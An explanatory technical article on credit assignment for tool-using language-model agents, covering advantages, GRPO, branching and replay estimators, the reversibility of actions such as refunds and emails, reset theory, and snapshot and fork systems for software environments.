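# Credit assignment for AI agents whose actions cannot be rewound

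## What credit assignment is and what rewinding contributes

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions in a long sequence caused a result that arrives only at the end. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and changes its behaviour to collect more. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it.

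The problem now matters for AI agents, which are large language models that carry out tasks by calling tools to query databases, run code, send messages and sometimes move money. Such an agent may take sixty steps and then receive a single number, often just 1 for success or 0 for failure. That number doesn't show which step decided the outcome. The obvious way to find out is to go back to one step, do something else and see whether the outcome changes. A chess program can do this repeatedly, but an agent can't take back an email it has already sent to a customer. Whoever trains the agent then has to get the same information some other way or make do with less of it.

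### Runs, value and advantage

A run, also called an episode, rollout or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task, from the agent's first action to the final result. The state at each point in a run consists of the conversation so far and the condition of every outside system that can affect the outcome. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives each available action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

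The value of a state, written V(s), is the average final reward from that state if the policy carries on as usual. Write Q(s, a) for the same average when the agent first takes action a and only then carries on as usual. The advantage is the difference:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The usual measure of credit is the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the agent ordinarily does in the same state. Pignatelli and colleagues found no agreed mathematical definition of credit in the field, so using the advantage is a convention, though a well-motivated one.

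Suppose a customer writes to a billing agent that a charge was wrong. The agent asks for the invoice 80% of the time, and 90% of those cases end correctly. The other 20% of the time, it immediately pays a refund that it cannot recall, and only 50% of those cases end correctly. The reward is 1 for a correct ending and 0 otherwise. The value of the opening state is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Asking for the invoice has an advantage of 0.90 − 0.82 = +0.08, and paying immediately has an advantage of 0.50 − 0.82 = −0.32. These advantages average to zero when weighted by how often the agent takes each action, because the value is itself the average over the agent's own choices.

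### How credit changes the agent

Policy-gradient methods adjust the model's parameters directly. For every action in a run, the training program computes the small change to the parameters that would make that action more probable, then scales the change by the action's credit. With J for the average final reward and π for the policy,

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

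A positive advantage makes the action more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely.

REINFORCE, a method from 1992, replaces A in the formula with the whole reward of the run, and the update is still correct on average. Subtracting a baseline from the reward also keeps the update correct on average, as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. This is because the probabilities must add up to one, so pushing every action up by the same amount has no effect. The choice of baseline affects only how noisy the update is. The value of the current state is a very good baseline, but nobody knows it in advance. PPO (proximal policy optimization), long a standard method for language models, trains a second model, called a critic, to estimate it.

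That critic is typically about as large as the model it serves, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, pointed out. The report introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. The model attempts the same question several times (64 in that work), and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. Each attempt's credit is its own reward minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and every token of the attempt receives the same credit. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) showed that the division gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never solves. Without it, run i in a group of G runs gets

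$$\hat A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Each run's reward is compared with an average that includes it, which slightly shrinks the credit. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that multiplying the credit by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of runs in the group, gives exactly the comparison with the other runs alone. For a group of eight, the factor is 8/7, and the credit's sign never changes.

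GRPO was developed for single-answer math problems but is now also used to train agents. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), mainly at Meta, still start from it in *Self-Credit* to train agents that take many turns, but they object that it gives every turn the same number.

### The lucky refund

In a large group of runs on the refund request, the average reward is close to 0.82. Every successful run therefore gets +0.18 and every failed run −0.82, whatever the agent did. A hundred runs would divide, on average, like this:

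| Action | Ending | Runs in 100 | Whole-run credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the invoice | Correct | 72 | +0.18 | +0.08 |
| Ask for the invoice | Wrong | 8 | −0.82 | +0.08 |
| Refund at once | Correct | 10 | +0.18 | −0.32 |
| Refund at once | Wrong | 10 | −0.82 | −0.32 |

The problem is in the third row, where ten hasty refunds that happened to turn out well receive the same +0.18 as a careful request for the invoice. Each of them pushes the agent towards more hasty refunds. The failed refunds correct this in the long run, since the average over all twenty is (10 × 0.18 − 10 × 0.82) / 20 = −0.32, which equals the advantage. Whole-run credit is therefore right on average here but badly wrong in single cases, so its reliability depends on how many runs the trainer can collect. Averaging over 25 refunds, which takes about 125 runs, still leaves a typical error of 0.1. In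 a group of eight runs, there is a 26% chance that at least one refund occurs and none fails, in which case no refund receives negative credit.

Decisions in the middle of a run fare worse. The group average estimates the value of the starting state, while the right yardstick for a decision at turn 30 is the value of the state at turn 30. With s₀ for the starting state, an action at step t receives on average

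$$A(s_t,a_t) + \big[V(s_t) - V(s_0)\big]$$

If the billing agent opened the wrong account at turn 3 and its chance of success fell from 0.82 to 0.30, the credit for every action from turn 4 until that chance changes again includes an extra −0.52, however sensible the action was. This extra term does not depend on the action, so it cancels over many visits to the same state, but during a long run through real software the same state may never come up again.

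Agent runs are long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, reports that a mathematics problem typically takes one turn, with 200 to 800 tokens at school level and 10,000 to 30,000 or more at competition level. On SWE-bench, where the agent repairs faults in real software projects, a run typically takes 20 to 100 turns or more and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, and one reported set-up averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. On OSWorld, where the agent operates a desktop computer, runs typically take 50 to 100 turns and up to a million tokens. A reward of 0 or 1 gives at most one bit of information about the whole run.

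Zhang estimates that at 100 turns the signal per action is roughly a hundred times weaker, relative to the noise, than in a single-turn task, but also warns that no multiplier based on length alone holds in general. The warning is safer to rely on, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the actions vary together. Even so, a single number shared among more decisions does not identify which of them mattered.

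### What going back adds

Now suppose the trainer can restore everything to the moment before the billing agent chose, and that what follows varies by chance. The trainer makes the agent ask for the invoice in a hundred continuations and pay at once in another hundred. The success rates come out near 0.90 and 0.50, with typical errors of 0.03 and 0.05, so the gap between the actions is clear. Because all the continuations start from the same state, differences earlier in the run don't affect the comparison. The trainer also gets as many samples of the rare action as of the common one.

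Zhang sets out when such a comparison measures a causal effect. Both branches must start from the same state and share the same policy for the later steps, the same time limit, the same scoring and the same treatment of randomness. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the effect of taking one action instead of the other under those conditions. A different policy for the later steps would define a different effect. Estimators built on branches differ mainly in where they branch and how often. All of them are difficult to use on a live account, where every trial refund pays out real money.

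### What the agent cannot see

A billing agent that queries a customer database gets back a few rows. It cannot see the rest of the database or what the customer's bank did that morning. Theorists call such a task partially observable, and the 90% and 50% in the refund example are averages over everything the agent cannot see.

This complicates rewinding. Suppose the company did charge half of the complaining customers twice, and only those customers should get a refund. The trainer restores the state for one double-charged customer and tries a refund a hundred times, and it succeeds every time. That result is correct for this customer but would mislead an agent that cannot tell the two kinds of customer apart. To recover the −0.32, the trainer has to average over many customers. Zhang makes the related criticism that most current methods do not separate a poor choice from a reasonable choice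 made without the necessary information.

Records of past cases can even leave it unclear which of two actions was better. Zhang gives a short proof, adapted here to billing. All the cases in a log look identical. The agent paid a refund in half of them and asked for the invoice in the other half, and every case ended well. The log doesn't show that the agent chose by a hidden flag on the account, refunding flagged customers and asking the rest for an invoice. In one possible world, refunds would have worked for everybody and asking would have failed for the flagged customers, so refunding has a success rate 0.5 higher than asking. In another, asking would have worked for everybody and refunds would have failed for the unflagged customers, so refunding has a success rate 0.5 lower. Both worlds produce the same log, so no calculation on it can recover even the sign of the credit. An agent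 that draws its actions at random, using only what the log records, avoids this particular problem because its choices cannot depend on the flag.

### Which actions allow a return

The agent's context is easy to restore because it is text, which the trainer can always cut back to an earlier point, as Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) note in *Revisable by Design*. The outside world can be restored only in part, and how much depends on what the agent did to it.

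Classical planning calls an action reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing harmful tool calls, starts from this definition. Zhai and colleagues sort software agents' actions into four classes. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. A reversible action has an exact inverse, as deleting a file undoes creating it. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can lead to an acceptable state, such as cancelling a booking and paying the fee. An irreversible action, such as a settled payment, can be neither reversed nor compensated for, except perhaps at a prohibitive cost. The idea of compensation comes from 1980s database research on long transactions.

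Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable, because the agent can send a correction. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) classes it as irreversible, because the software cannot restore the earlier state by itself, and *CoAgent* (2026) lists external mail with payments among the operations that cannot be reversed at all. Calling email compensable is reasonable for a business that wants to repair a mistake, but the stricter classification is correct for credit assignment. A correction can limit the damage, but the customer has still read both messages, so an alternative action tried at that point starts from a different state and cannot be compared directly with the original email.

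*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the prior state must exist, the agent must have the authority to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. Because of the third requirement, a backup can't undo a disclosure. The record often has to be made before the action. For example, the tools in *CoAgent* copy a database before deleting it, because nothing would be left to rebuild it from afterward.

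Waghmare and Sufi also labelled 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. They judged that 62.1% of the tools have no external effects, 5.8% let the earlier state be restored, 3.4% allow compensation at a known cost, 7.3% are hard to recover from and 21.5% are irreversible. These draft labels are rough. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were stricter.

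A side effect is a change that an action makes outside the state that the training system records and can restore. Some side effects look trivial. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the documented way to undo a commit in Git, a version-control system, restored the branch and the files but lost the markers of an unfinished merge. With the refund, the side effect is the purpose of the action, because the money goes to a bank account that no copy of the company's servers includes. A trainer can restore those servers perfectly, but that doesn't reverse the payment. Rollback mechanisms of any kind are uncommon in the research literature. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found one in only 27 of the 435 works it coded.

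### Four levels of access

What a trainer can learn about a single decision depends on how much of the environment they can reset. The practical cases fall into four levels, ordered from the greatest ability to reset to the least.

| Level of access | In the refund example | Methods that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Restore any earlier state | Return to the moment before the choice and try both actions | Branching and replay, whether on software snapshots, in simulators or in learned world models |
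| Restart the task | Begin the same complaint again, with the account as it was | GRPO and other group averages |
| Meet the same state again by chance | Wait until another run arrives at a matching complaint and account | Step-by-step comparisons between runs |
| One pass only | Handle this customer once | Learned critics, estimates from logged data, hindsight estimates, learning from live use |

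Simulators and world models offer the top level only inside a substitute for the real environment. Logged data must meet a separate condition called overlap, which means that the log must contain each action of interest in comparable situations. Some methods also span two levels. For example, GiGPO, an extension of GRPO, restarts a task to collect a group of runs, then looks for turns at which several runs happened to receive an identical observation. According to Yin and colleagues, it also assigns each action taken at such a turn a credit relative to the other actions taken there.

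GRPO never returns to the middle of a run, but it does require undoing everything the previous run did before starting the next. This is easy for a mathematics problem. For a refund request, a group of eight runs contains 1.6 refunds on average. On a live account those are real payments, and once one is made, later runs no longer start where the first did.

Being able to restore earlier states, instead of only restarting, makes a provable difference. In *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) studied a learner that can reset to any state it has already met. They proved that, for a broad class of problems, such a learner needs only a set of candidate value functions that includes the right one. Existing guarantees for learners without resets require considerably more. Resets help because the learner can take the same action in the same state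 many times and average what follows, while a single pass yields only one sample. Their most general algorithm is too slow to run in practice, but they also give a faster one that requires stronger assumptions.

Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) found in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that a learner with the same power to reset can still need an unmanageable number of runs if it has only a set of candidate policies and no candidate value functions. This is true even when the set contains the best possible policy. Mhammedi and colleagues also point out a circularity, since the learner has to explore before it can tell which states are worth revisiting.

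## Credit from branching and replay

A trainer who can return to the middle of a run can measure credit by counting successes. The trainer goes back to the state before a decision, lets the agent finish the task K times from there, and averages the K final rewards. That average estimates the value of the state. The trainer then does the same from the state after the decision and subtracts:

$$\hat V(s_t)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k,\qquad \hat A(s_t,a_t)=\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$$

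Here R_k is the final reward of continuation k. The estimate needs no critic and is correct on average for any K, though a small K makes it noisy.

Suppose the trainer runs eight continuations from the opening state of the refund example and eight more after the agent has asked for the invoice. The expected averages are 0.82 and 0.90. The difference, +0.08, is the credit for asking for the invoice, but its standard error (its typical error) is 0.17, about twice as large.

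The same sixteen continuations tell more if the trainer dictates the action, with eight branches that ask for the invoice and eight that refund at once. The expected gap is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{8}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{8}}\approx 0.21$$

In about one such comparison in twenty, the refunds still do at least as well as the requests. Because the agent asks 80% of the time, the 0.40 gap gives asking an advantage of 0.2 × 0.40 = +0.08 and refunding an advantage of −0.8 × 0.40 = −0.32, with standard errors of 0.04 and 0.16. Halving these errors takes four times as many branches. This version works when the trainer can list the alternatives, which is harder when an action is a free-form message.

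### Origins in mathematics

Branching came to language models through mathematics, where the state is only text and a program can check the answer. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted to label each step of a written solution without paying people to do it. A second model wrote eight completions from each step, and the researchers checked the final answers. The soft label for a step is the share of its completions that reach the right answer, which is the average above with K = 8. The hard label is 1 if any completion reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise.

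They trained a step-scoring model on the hard labels, which fitted easily into an ordinary language-model pipeline. But hard labels lose a lot of information. Even after a hasty refund, there is a 99.6% chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds, so both of the billing agent's actions would almost always get a 1. Using the scorer's output to reward each step still raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH set. A scorer that judged only whole solutions brought the same model to 81.8% and 31.3%, so the step labels account for about two points of the gain on each set.

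*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) dropped the scorer and used the averages directly as credit. It kept PPO but replaced the critic with nine continuations from each step of a solution, and gave every token in a step the same advantage. Each round of training took up to five times as long as with ordinary PPO for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as long for a 7-billion-parameter one. But the models reached PPO's best accuracy on MATH in about a third and two thirds of the time PPO took, respectively. Accuracy rose as the number of continuations per step, K, increased from 1 to 3 to 9.

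They also tested the critic they had replaced. They took five possible next steps from one state, measured the true value of each with 256 continuations, and checked which one the critic ranked first. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance. It had looked well trained by the standard measure of fit, which suggests that it had learned which problems were easy more than which steps were good.

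Credit estimates become noisier when the agent deals with anything besides its own text. The next state is certain when a model writes a token, but when the billing agent asks for an invoice, it depends on the customer's reply. The difference between the two averages therefore combines the value of asking with the luck of that reply. The luck cancels out over many replies, but it is a source of noise that VinePPO did not have.

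### Trees of runs

Branching takes less computation than starting over for each run. If the shared beginning takes C_p units of computation and each ending takes C_c, then K separate runs take K(C_p + C_c), while K branches take C_p + K·C_c (*Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL*, 2026). With a 50-turn beginning, 10-turn endings and K = 8, separate runs take 480 turns and branches take 130. The formula leaves out the work of restoring the environment, which is nearly nothing for text but can be large for a computer running many programs.

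Tree-based methods also train on their extra continuations, which VinePPO uses only to estimate values. The runs for one task form a tree whose branches share their early turns, and the final rewards are averaged back towards the root. The methods differ mainly in what they compare a branch with. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares each run separately with the runs in its own tree and with those in all the trees for the task, because a single small tree gives an unreliable baseline. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) compares each branch with the average of the other branches from the same fork, and passes a reduced share of the result to the turns before the fork.

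Branching methods sample only a few continuations at each fork. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) starts with four runs per problem and forks each run once into two further endings. With two continuations per action, the refund gap of 0.40 would have a standard error of 0.41. The estimate from a single fork is too noisy to trust much, so these methods depend on averaging over many forks and tasks.

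Uneven trees can also bias the averages. Suppose the agent's two sampled actions are one request and one refund, and the trainer then grows seven endings under the refund but only one under the request. The expected plain average over the eight endings is 0.55, although the average value of the two actions is 0.70. *CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this bias by averaging over the actions at each fork before moving up the tree. An action's credit is then the value of the state after it minus the value of the state before it. This estimate is correct on average for a tree of any shape, provided the agent draws the actions at each fork independently from its own policy.

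### Choosing where to return

A trainer can't branch at every turn of a sixty-turn run, and at most turns it wouldn't be worth the effort. Shen and colleagues took 294 states from a search agent's work on 70 questions, resampled the action at each one, and let the agent finish with its most likely choices. Changing the action barely affected the reward in over half of the states, but in around a tenth the reward had a standard deviation above 0.4.

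Finding those states by resampling takes a lot of compute, so the method branched most where the agent was least certain which action to take. The trained agent was more accurate than one trained with GRPO, and training updated 72% fewer actions. Uncertainty is an imperfect guide because it misses confident mistakes. If a billing agent paid hasty refunds 99% of the time, its uncertainty would be low, and the trainer would rarely branch at that decision even though it needed branching most.

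*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing which point in a failed attempt to return to. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) returns to a random step. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) has the model identify the first wrong step in its failed attempt and returns to the point just before it. With either method, the model writes four new endings from that point, and each ending's credit is its reward relative to the other endings, as in GRPO. Training updates the model only on the endings, not on the beginning they share. The rest of the batch is four ordinary attempts from the start.

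Samanta and colleagues' theoretical case for choosing the return point is that random choice dilutes the gain. A state is improvable if some action there beats the agent's usual behaviour by at least a margin τ, and p is the chance that a state drawn from the agent's own runs is improvable. If the other states offer almost no gain, the average gain measured from random returns is only about pτ. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so detecting a signal p times as large takes 1/p² times as many samples. They prove that a trainer with a perfect test for improvable states avoids this dilution. It needs only p² times as many samples as random returns do, and its guaranteed improvement per update is 1/(2p) times as large. For p = 0.1, that means a hundredth of the samples and five times the guaranteed improvement.

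The theorem covers a single update and counts only the resource-intensive continuations. The trainer still has to screen about 1/p states for each one used. Nobody has a perfect test, and SRPO uses the model's own assessment instead.

Samanta and colleagues trained two models on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten benchmarks. SRPO had the best score on seven with Qwen2.5-14B and on six with OLMo-3-7B. The gains over GRPO were uneven. With the Qwen model, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 74.9% on strategic reasoning questions and from 26.9% to 45.5% on physics questions, though the physics scores varied a lot between the three training runs. On olympiad problems, the kind used in training, SRPO scored 25.5% and GRPO 25.0%, both below the untrained model's 26.0%. On programming problems, SRPO reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than GRPO.

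RRPO did about as well as GRPO, so most of the benefit came from the choice of step. However, with Claude Opus 4.5 as judge, about half of SRPO's return points on programming problems came after the real error. At least one of four new endings succeeded in 28.7% of cases when the shared beginning was sound, compared with 16.3% when it already contained the error. The results support returning to a chosen step in reasoning, but none of these tests involved an agent acting on outside systems, so they don't show whether this helps with tool use.

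### When a difference between branches is a causal effect

Zhang gives the general result behind all these methods. Let z be the complete state just before an action a, let a′ be an alternative drawn from a stated reference distribution q, and let ρ stand for the rules governing everything afterward. The credit of a is then

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[R(a)-R(a')\;\big|\;\text{same } z,\ a'\sim q,\ \rho\big]$$

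The average difference in reward between branches is an unbiased estimate of this quantity only if, as before, the branches share the starting state and the rules that follow it. The full result also requires that both actions be possible in that state and that each action do the same thing whenever a branch takes it. In addition, the states tested must come from the distribution that the claim is about.

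The same action can have different credits, each correct for its reference distribution q, which is easy to overlook. Asking for the invoice has a credit of +0.40 if the reference is the refund and +0.08 if it is the agent's usual mixture of asking and refunding.

The branches can share the same random draws, which often reduces the noise. Suppose every customer who would end up satisfied after a refund would also end up satisfied after being asked for the invoice. Trying both actions on copies of the same eight customers then lowers the standard error of the gap from 0.21 to 0.17 without changing the expected gap.

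Zhang sorts claims about credit into four grades according to the evidence behind them.

| Grade of evidence | What it rests on | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Restored intervention | The trainer restores the state and carries out both actions | Try both actions from exact copies of the case |
| Causal estimate from observation | Records contain both actions in comparable states, with no hidden reason for the choice | Compare past refunds with past requests |
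| Model-relative counterfactual | A model produces the outcome of the action not taken | Have a language model write how the case would have gone |
| Prediction or proxy | A score that tends to go with success | Compare a critic's scores for the two actions |

A method from any grade may train a good agent, but the grade limits what its user can claim about which action caused a result. Zhang places scores from critics, judges and world models in the lower two grades until somebody has checked them against real continuations or interventions. The text of a run is not enough for that check, because it can fail to show even whether an action's credit should be positive or negative.

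### Text, decoder and environment

VinePPO returns to an earlier state by feeding the text up to that point back into the model. This restores even the model's own state only approximately, though Kazemnejad and colleagues treat it as a full reset. As a language model writes, the software running it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the KV cache. Re-feeding the text recomputes these results with slightly different rounding, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions depends on how the software groups its work. When two possible next tokens are almost tied, these differences can change which one the model writes, and everything after it.

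*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured the effect in three models on school mathematics problems. Where the top two tokens were nearly tied, Matteson swapped the chosen token for the runner-up, ran several continuations of each, and took the difference in success as the credit. Matteson measured this credit twice from the stored decoder state and once by re-feeding the text, using the same random seeds each time.

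The two nominally identical passes disagreed about whether the credit was positive, zero or negative in 9% to 23% of the cases where any pass found an effect, and re-feeding added another 14 to 28 percentage points. Most of the changes were between zero and a nonzero value, and few reversed the sign. The errors averaged out to roughly zero, so re-feeding is largely safe for methods that average over many tokens, but not for those that pick out a few critical ones. For one model, only 34% of the tokens selected by either re-feeding or exact resumption were selected by both, compared with 63% for two exact passes.

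With existing software that keeps the arithmetic in a fixed order, all three passes gave identical results, though they ran somewhat slower. The experiment covered one engine, one type of processor and only tokens that were nearly tied, so the percentages don't apply to tokens in general. Matteson also develops a tool for saving decoder states, but other people developed the software that fixes the order. Zhang's recommendation follows from these results, namely that anyone who reports credit from branches should repeat some identical branches and publish how often they disagree.

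Neither re-feeding nor exact resumption restores the environment. If the agent deleted a file at turn 12, restoring the first eleven turns of text leaves the file deleted, so the conversation no longer matches the disk. *SPROUT* (2026), a training method for software-engineering agents, therefore branches only from points that have both a saved disk and the matching conversation.

When an environment has no saved copies, the trainer can sometimes reset the task and repeat the recorded actions up to the chosen point. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) does this in two text-based worlds, and notes that the method works only if the environment responds the same way every time and outside state can be reset. Even if each action has a 99% chance of getting its original response again, a replay of fifty actions succeeds only about 60% of the time.

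### What theory proves about going back

The theoretical results on resets mostly concern the number of runs a learner needs. In the work of Mhammedi and colleagues, the learner can return to any state it has already visited, and part of its advantage comes from repeating the same action there. A learner tests a candidate value function by checking whether the value of a state matches the average value one step later. If it has seen only one next state, a mismatch may mean that the function is wrong or just that the next state was unusual. Returning K times to the same state and action lets the learner distinguish these explanations. It needs resets only during training, not to run the finished policy.

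*Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) adds a proven saving in computation, apparently the first of its kind, for problems in which a small set of hidden states produces rich observations.

*The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) extends the comparison to language models with a deliberately hard case. One hidden sequence of H tokens is correct. The model slightly favours the right next token while it is on that sequence, but after one wrong token its predictions carry no information. A learner that always starts from the beginning has to get every earlier token right by luck before it can learn anything about the last one.

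With a vocabulary of ten tokens, a path of thirty tokens, and a probability of 0.5 for each right token, Rege's bound requires at least 179 million runs from the start to tell apart two paths that differ in their final token. A learner that can return to any partial path it has already built recovers the whole path with 95% probability from 2,640 single-token samples, because it determines each token before moving to the next. Seeing the model's full probabilities along each run doesn't help the learner without resets, since it still has to reach the informative part. Rege proves a similar exponential gap for a standard training objective with the same reward in both cases. The example is a worst case, but it resembles a long agent task in which one early mistake makes everything later uninformative.

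Resets are still not enough for a learner that has only a set of candidate policies. Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, cites a lower bound showing that even if such a learner can start from states spread across the whole task, the number of runs it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task when the set is not guaranteed to contain a best policy. Resetting lets a learner measure one decision well, but the learner also needs a way to apply what it learned to other states.

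### Emails, payments, web pages and people

Real agents break the conditions of the restored-state result in different ways. An agent that emails a customer can't start the second branch from the same state as the first, because the customer has already read the first branch's message. Part of the difference in reward between the branches then comes from the order in which they ran.

A payment breaks the same condition at the bank, and it also changes the effect of repeating the action. If an agent refunds a charge that has already been refunded, the bank may reject the second refund or pay the customer twice. Even *Planarian* (2026), a system built to restore agents' environments, can keep branches separate in a remote service only if the service supports separate branches.

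A web page can change even if the agent does nothing. Prices change, sites show different versions to different visitors, and a service may refuse a request it accepted a minute earlier. If the trainer runs all the branches for one action on Monday and all those for the other on Tuesday, any difference in results could reflect the day as well as the action. Running the branches in random order turns this drift into noise, which more branches can average out. The result is then an average over the pages the agent met rather than an estimate for any one page.

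A human reply is the hardest case because the trainer gets only one draw. The billing agent can't ask the same customer the same question eight times and treat the answers as independent, since the customer remembers the earlier ones. If the trainer randomly assigns actions to different customers, it can estimate each action's average effect, but not what would have happened in any single case. A simulated customer can be reset, so the trainer can draw independent replies from the same starting point. The resulting credit holds for the simulated customer, but its accuracy for real people depends on how closely the simulation matches them.

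## Snapshots and forks of software environments

A trainer who controls the machines can return much of the software an agent works on to an earlier state. If the billing agent works on a test copy of the company's servers, the trainer can save the state of those test servers, called a snapshot, just before a decision and fork every branch from it. Whether the credit computed from these branches is correct depends on what the snapshot leaves out.

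### What must be saved together

An agent's state is spread over at least three places. The model's context holds the conversation, files hold code, databases and installed packages, and the memory of running programs holds things like an open database session or a half-completed web form. Restoring only some of these produces a combination that never occurred in the original run.

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with restoring only part of an environment. If only the files are restored, a program that kept running still holds the contents of files that no longer exist, and if only the program is restored, it works on files that later actions have changed. For example, if the trainer restores the billing agent's ledger file but leaves the accounting program running, the program still has the refund in memory and may write it back into the ledger at the next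 save. The coding-agent frameworks SWE-agent and OpenHands have a version of this problem because they reset a project's files with Git but don't save the running processes. Restoring the project folder can also miss files elsewhere on the disk, such as packages the agent installed.

A desktop snapshot has to save more than files and memory. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) also lists browser tabs, cookies, windows, display buffers, the clipboard, terminal sessions, local services and network connections. Windows are awkward to save because the program that draws them often runs outside the part of the machine being saved. TClone moves that program inside, so that a restored application and its screen match.

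*Branching Policy Optimization* (BPO) formally defines this requirement as "snapshot fidelity". After a restore, every action must lead to each possible next state with the same probability as before the snapshot. The restored machine can differ in ways that don't affect what happens next. BPO's proof that its credit is correct on average assumes snapshot fidelity. In its software-repair experiments, however, the snapshots save a container's files but not its running programs, so the assumption holds there only if no running program affects the outcome.

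### Layers, process checkpoints and small virtual machines

Copying a whole disk at every turn would be slow and would mostly copy data that hadn't changed. Dong and colleagues found that an average step of a coding agent's search changed 12.2% of process memory and about 0.005% of the file data. With copy-on-write, all branches share one copy of the data, and a branch gets a private copy of a piece only when it first writes to it.

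Linux can snapshot files with overlayfs, which stacks read-only layers under a single writable one. The system takes a snapshot by freezing the writable layer and adding an empty one on top, and it restores the snapshot by returning to the earlier stack. Standard overlayfs fixes the stack when the file system starts, so changing it requires closing every open file first. DeltaBox modifies overlayfs to switch layers while programs run, which takes 0.19 milliseconds during a restore.

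The usual Linux tool for saving and restoring running programs is CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace). It freezes a group of processes, writes their memory, threads and open-file records to disk, and later rebuilds them. Snapshots take more time and disk space when the processes use more memory, and each restored copy needs as much memory as the original.

A microVM (a small virtual machine) has its own operating-system kernel, so it isolates the agent more strongly than a container, which shares the host's kernel. A microVM snapshot saves all of the guest machine's memory, including much that is unrelated to the task. With Firecracker, a widely used microVM system, the operator must also save the disk separately and keep it consistent with the saved memory.

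Dong and colleagues timed several combinations on recorded searches by a coding agent:

| Method | Average checkpoint | Average restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, then rerun every earlier command | 313 ms, once per run | 14,221 ms |
| CRIU with file copies | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox (microVM) | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B (microVM) | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

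DeltaBox gets its speed from fork, the Unix operation that duplicates a process without copying its memory. After each action, the agent's worker process forks, and the duplicate stays frozen as a template. To return to that point, DeltaBox switches the file layers and forks the template. The 10.83 ms of checkpoint work happens while the agent waits for the language model's next reply, so it causes no delay. DeltaBox also writes a CRIU copy in the background, for use when the template has been dropped to free memory or the worker still has other threads running. Restoring from that copy takes 9.29 ms.

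In replays of twelve searches, the two microVM systems spent 39% to 51% of the total time saving and restoring state, while DeltaBox spent 1% to 2%. The replays measured only speed, so they don't show whether an agent learns better. DeltaBox's snapshots also cover less than a full microVM snapshot, leaving out the virtual machine's kernel and files outside the task's repository. All branches of a task share that virtual machine, so a branch that changed a system-wide setting could affect later branches.

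Scoring a branch can change its state, because running a project's tests leaves temporary files and caches behind. DeltaBox takes a checkpoint before running the tests, records the result and then restores the checkpoint. If a trainer scores intermediate states without restoring them afterward, the next branch may start from a slightly different state.

### Forking live sessions

Plain fork fails on larger applications because it copies only one thread of one process. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) forks a whole running container instead. It builds on gVisor, an ordinary program that does the work of a Linux kernel for the software inside the container. gVisor keeps the records of processes, files and internal connections in its own memory, so it can duplicate them without special privileges on the host.

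Forking helps most with programs that take a long time to load. In one chip-design session, saving the state and loading it into a new copy of the program took 86.5 seconds, while forking took 1.03 seconds. For a larger design, the time fell from 185.7 to 3.01 seconds. Six forked copies of the smaller session used 7.5 GB of memory right after forking, compared with 25.1 GB for six copies loaded separately. After each copy had made its own edits, the forked copies used 12.2 GB and the separately loaded ones 27.9 GB. Guo and colleagues ran these tests without a language model and timed only the copying. In the full design process, the program's routing step takes most of the time.

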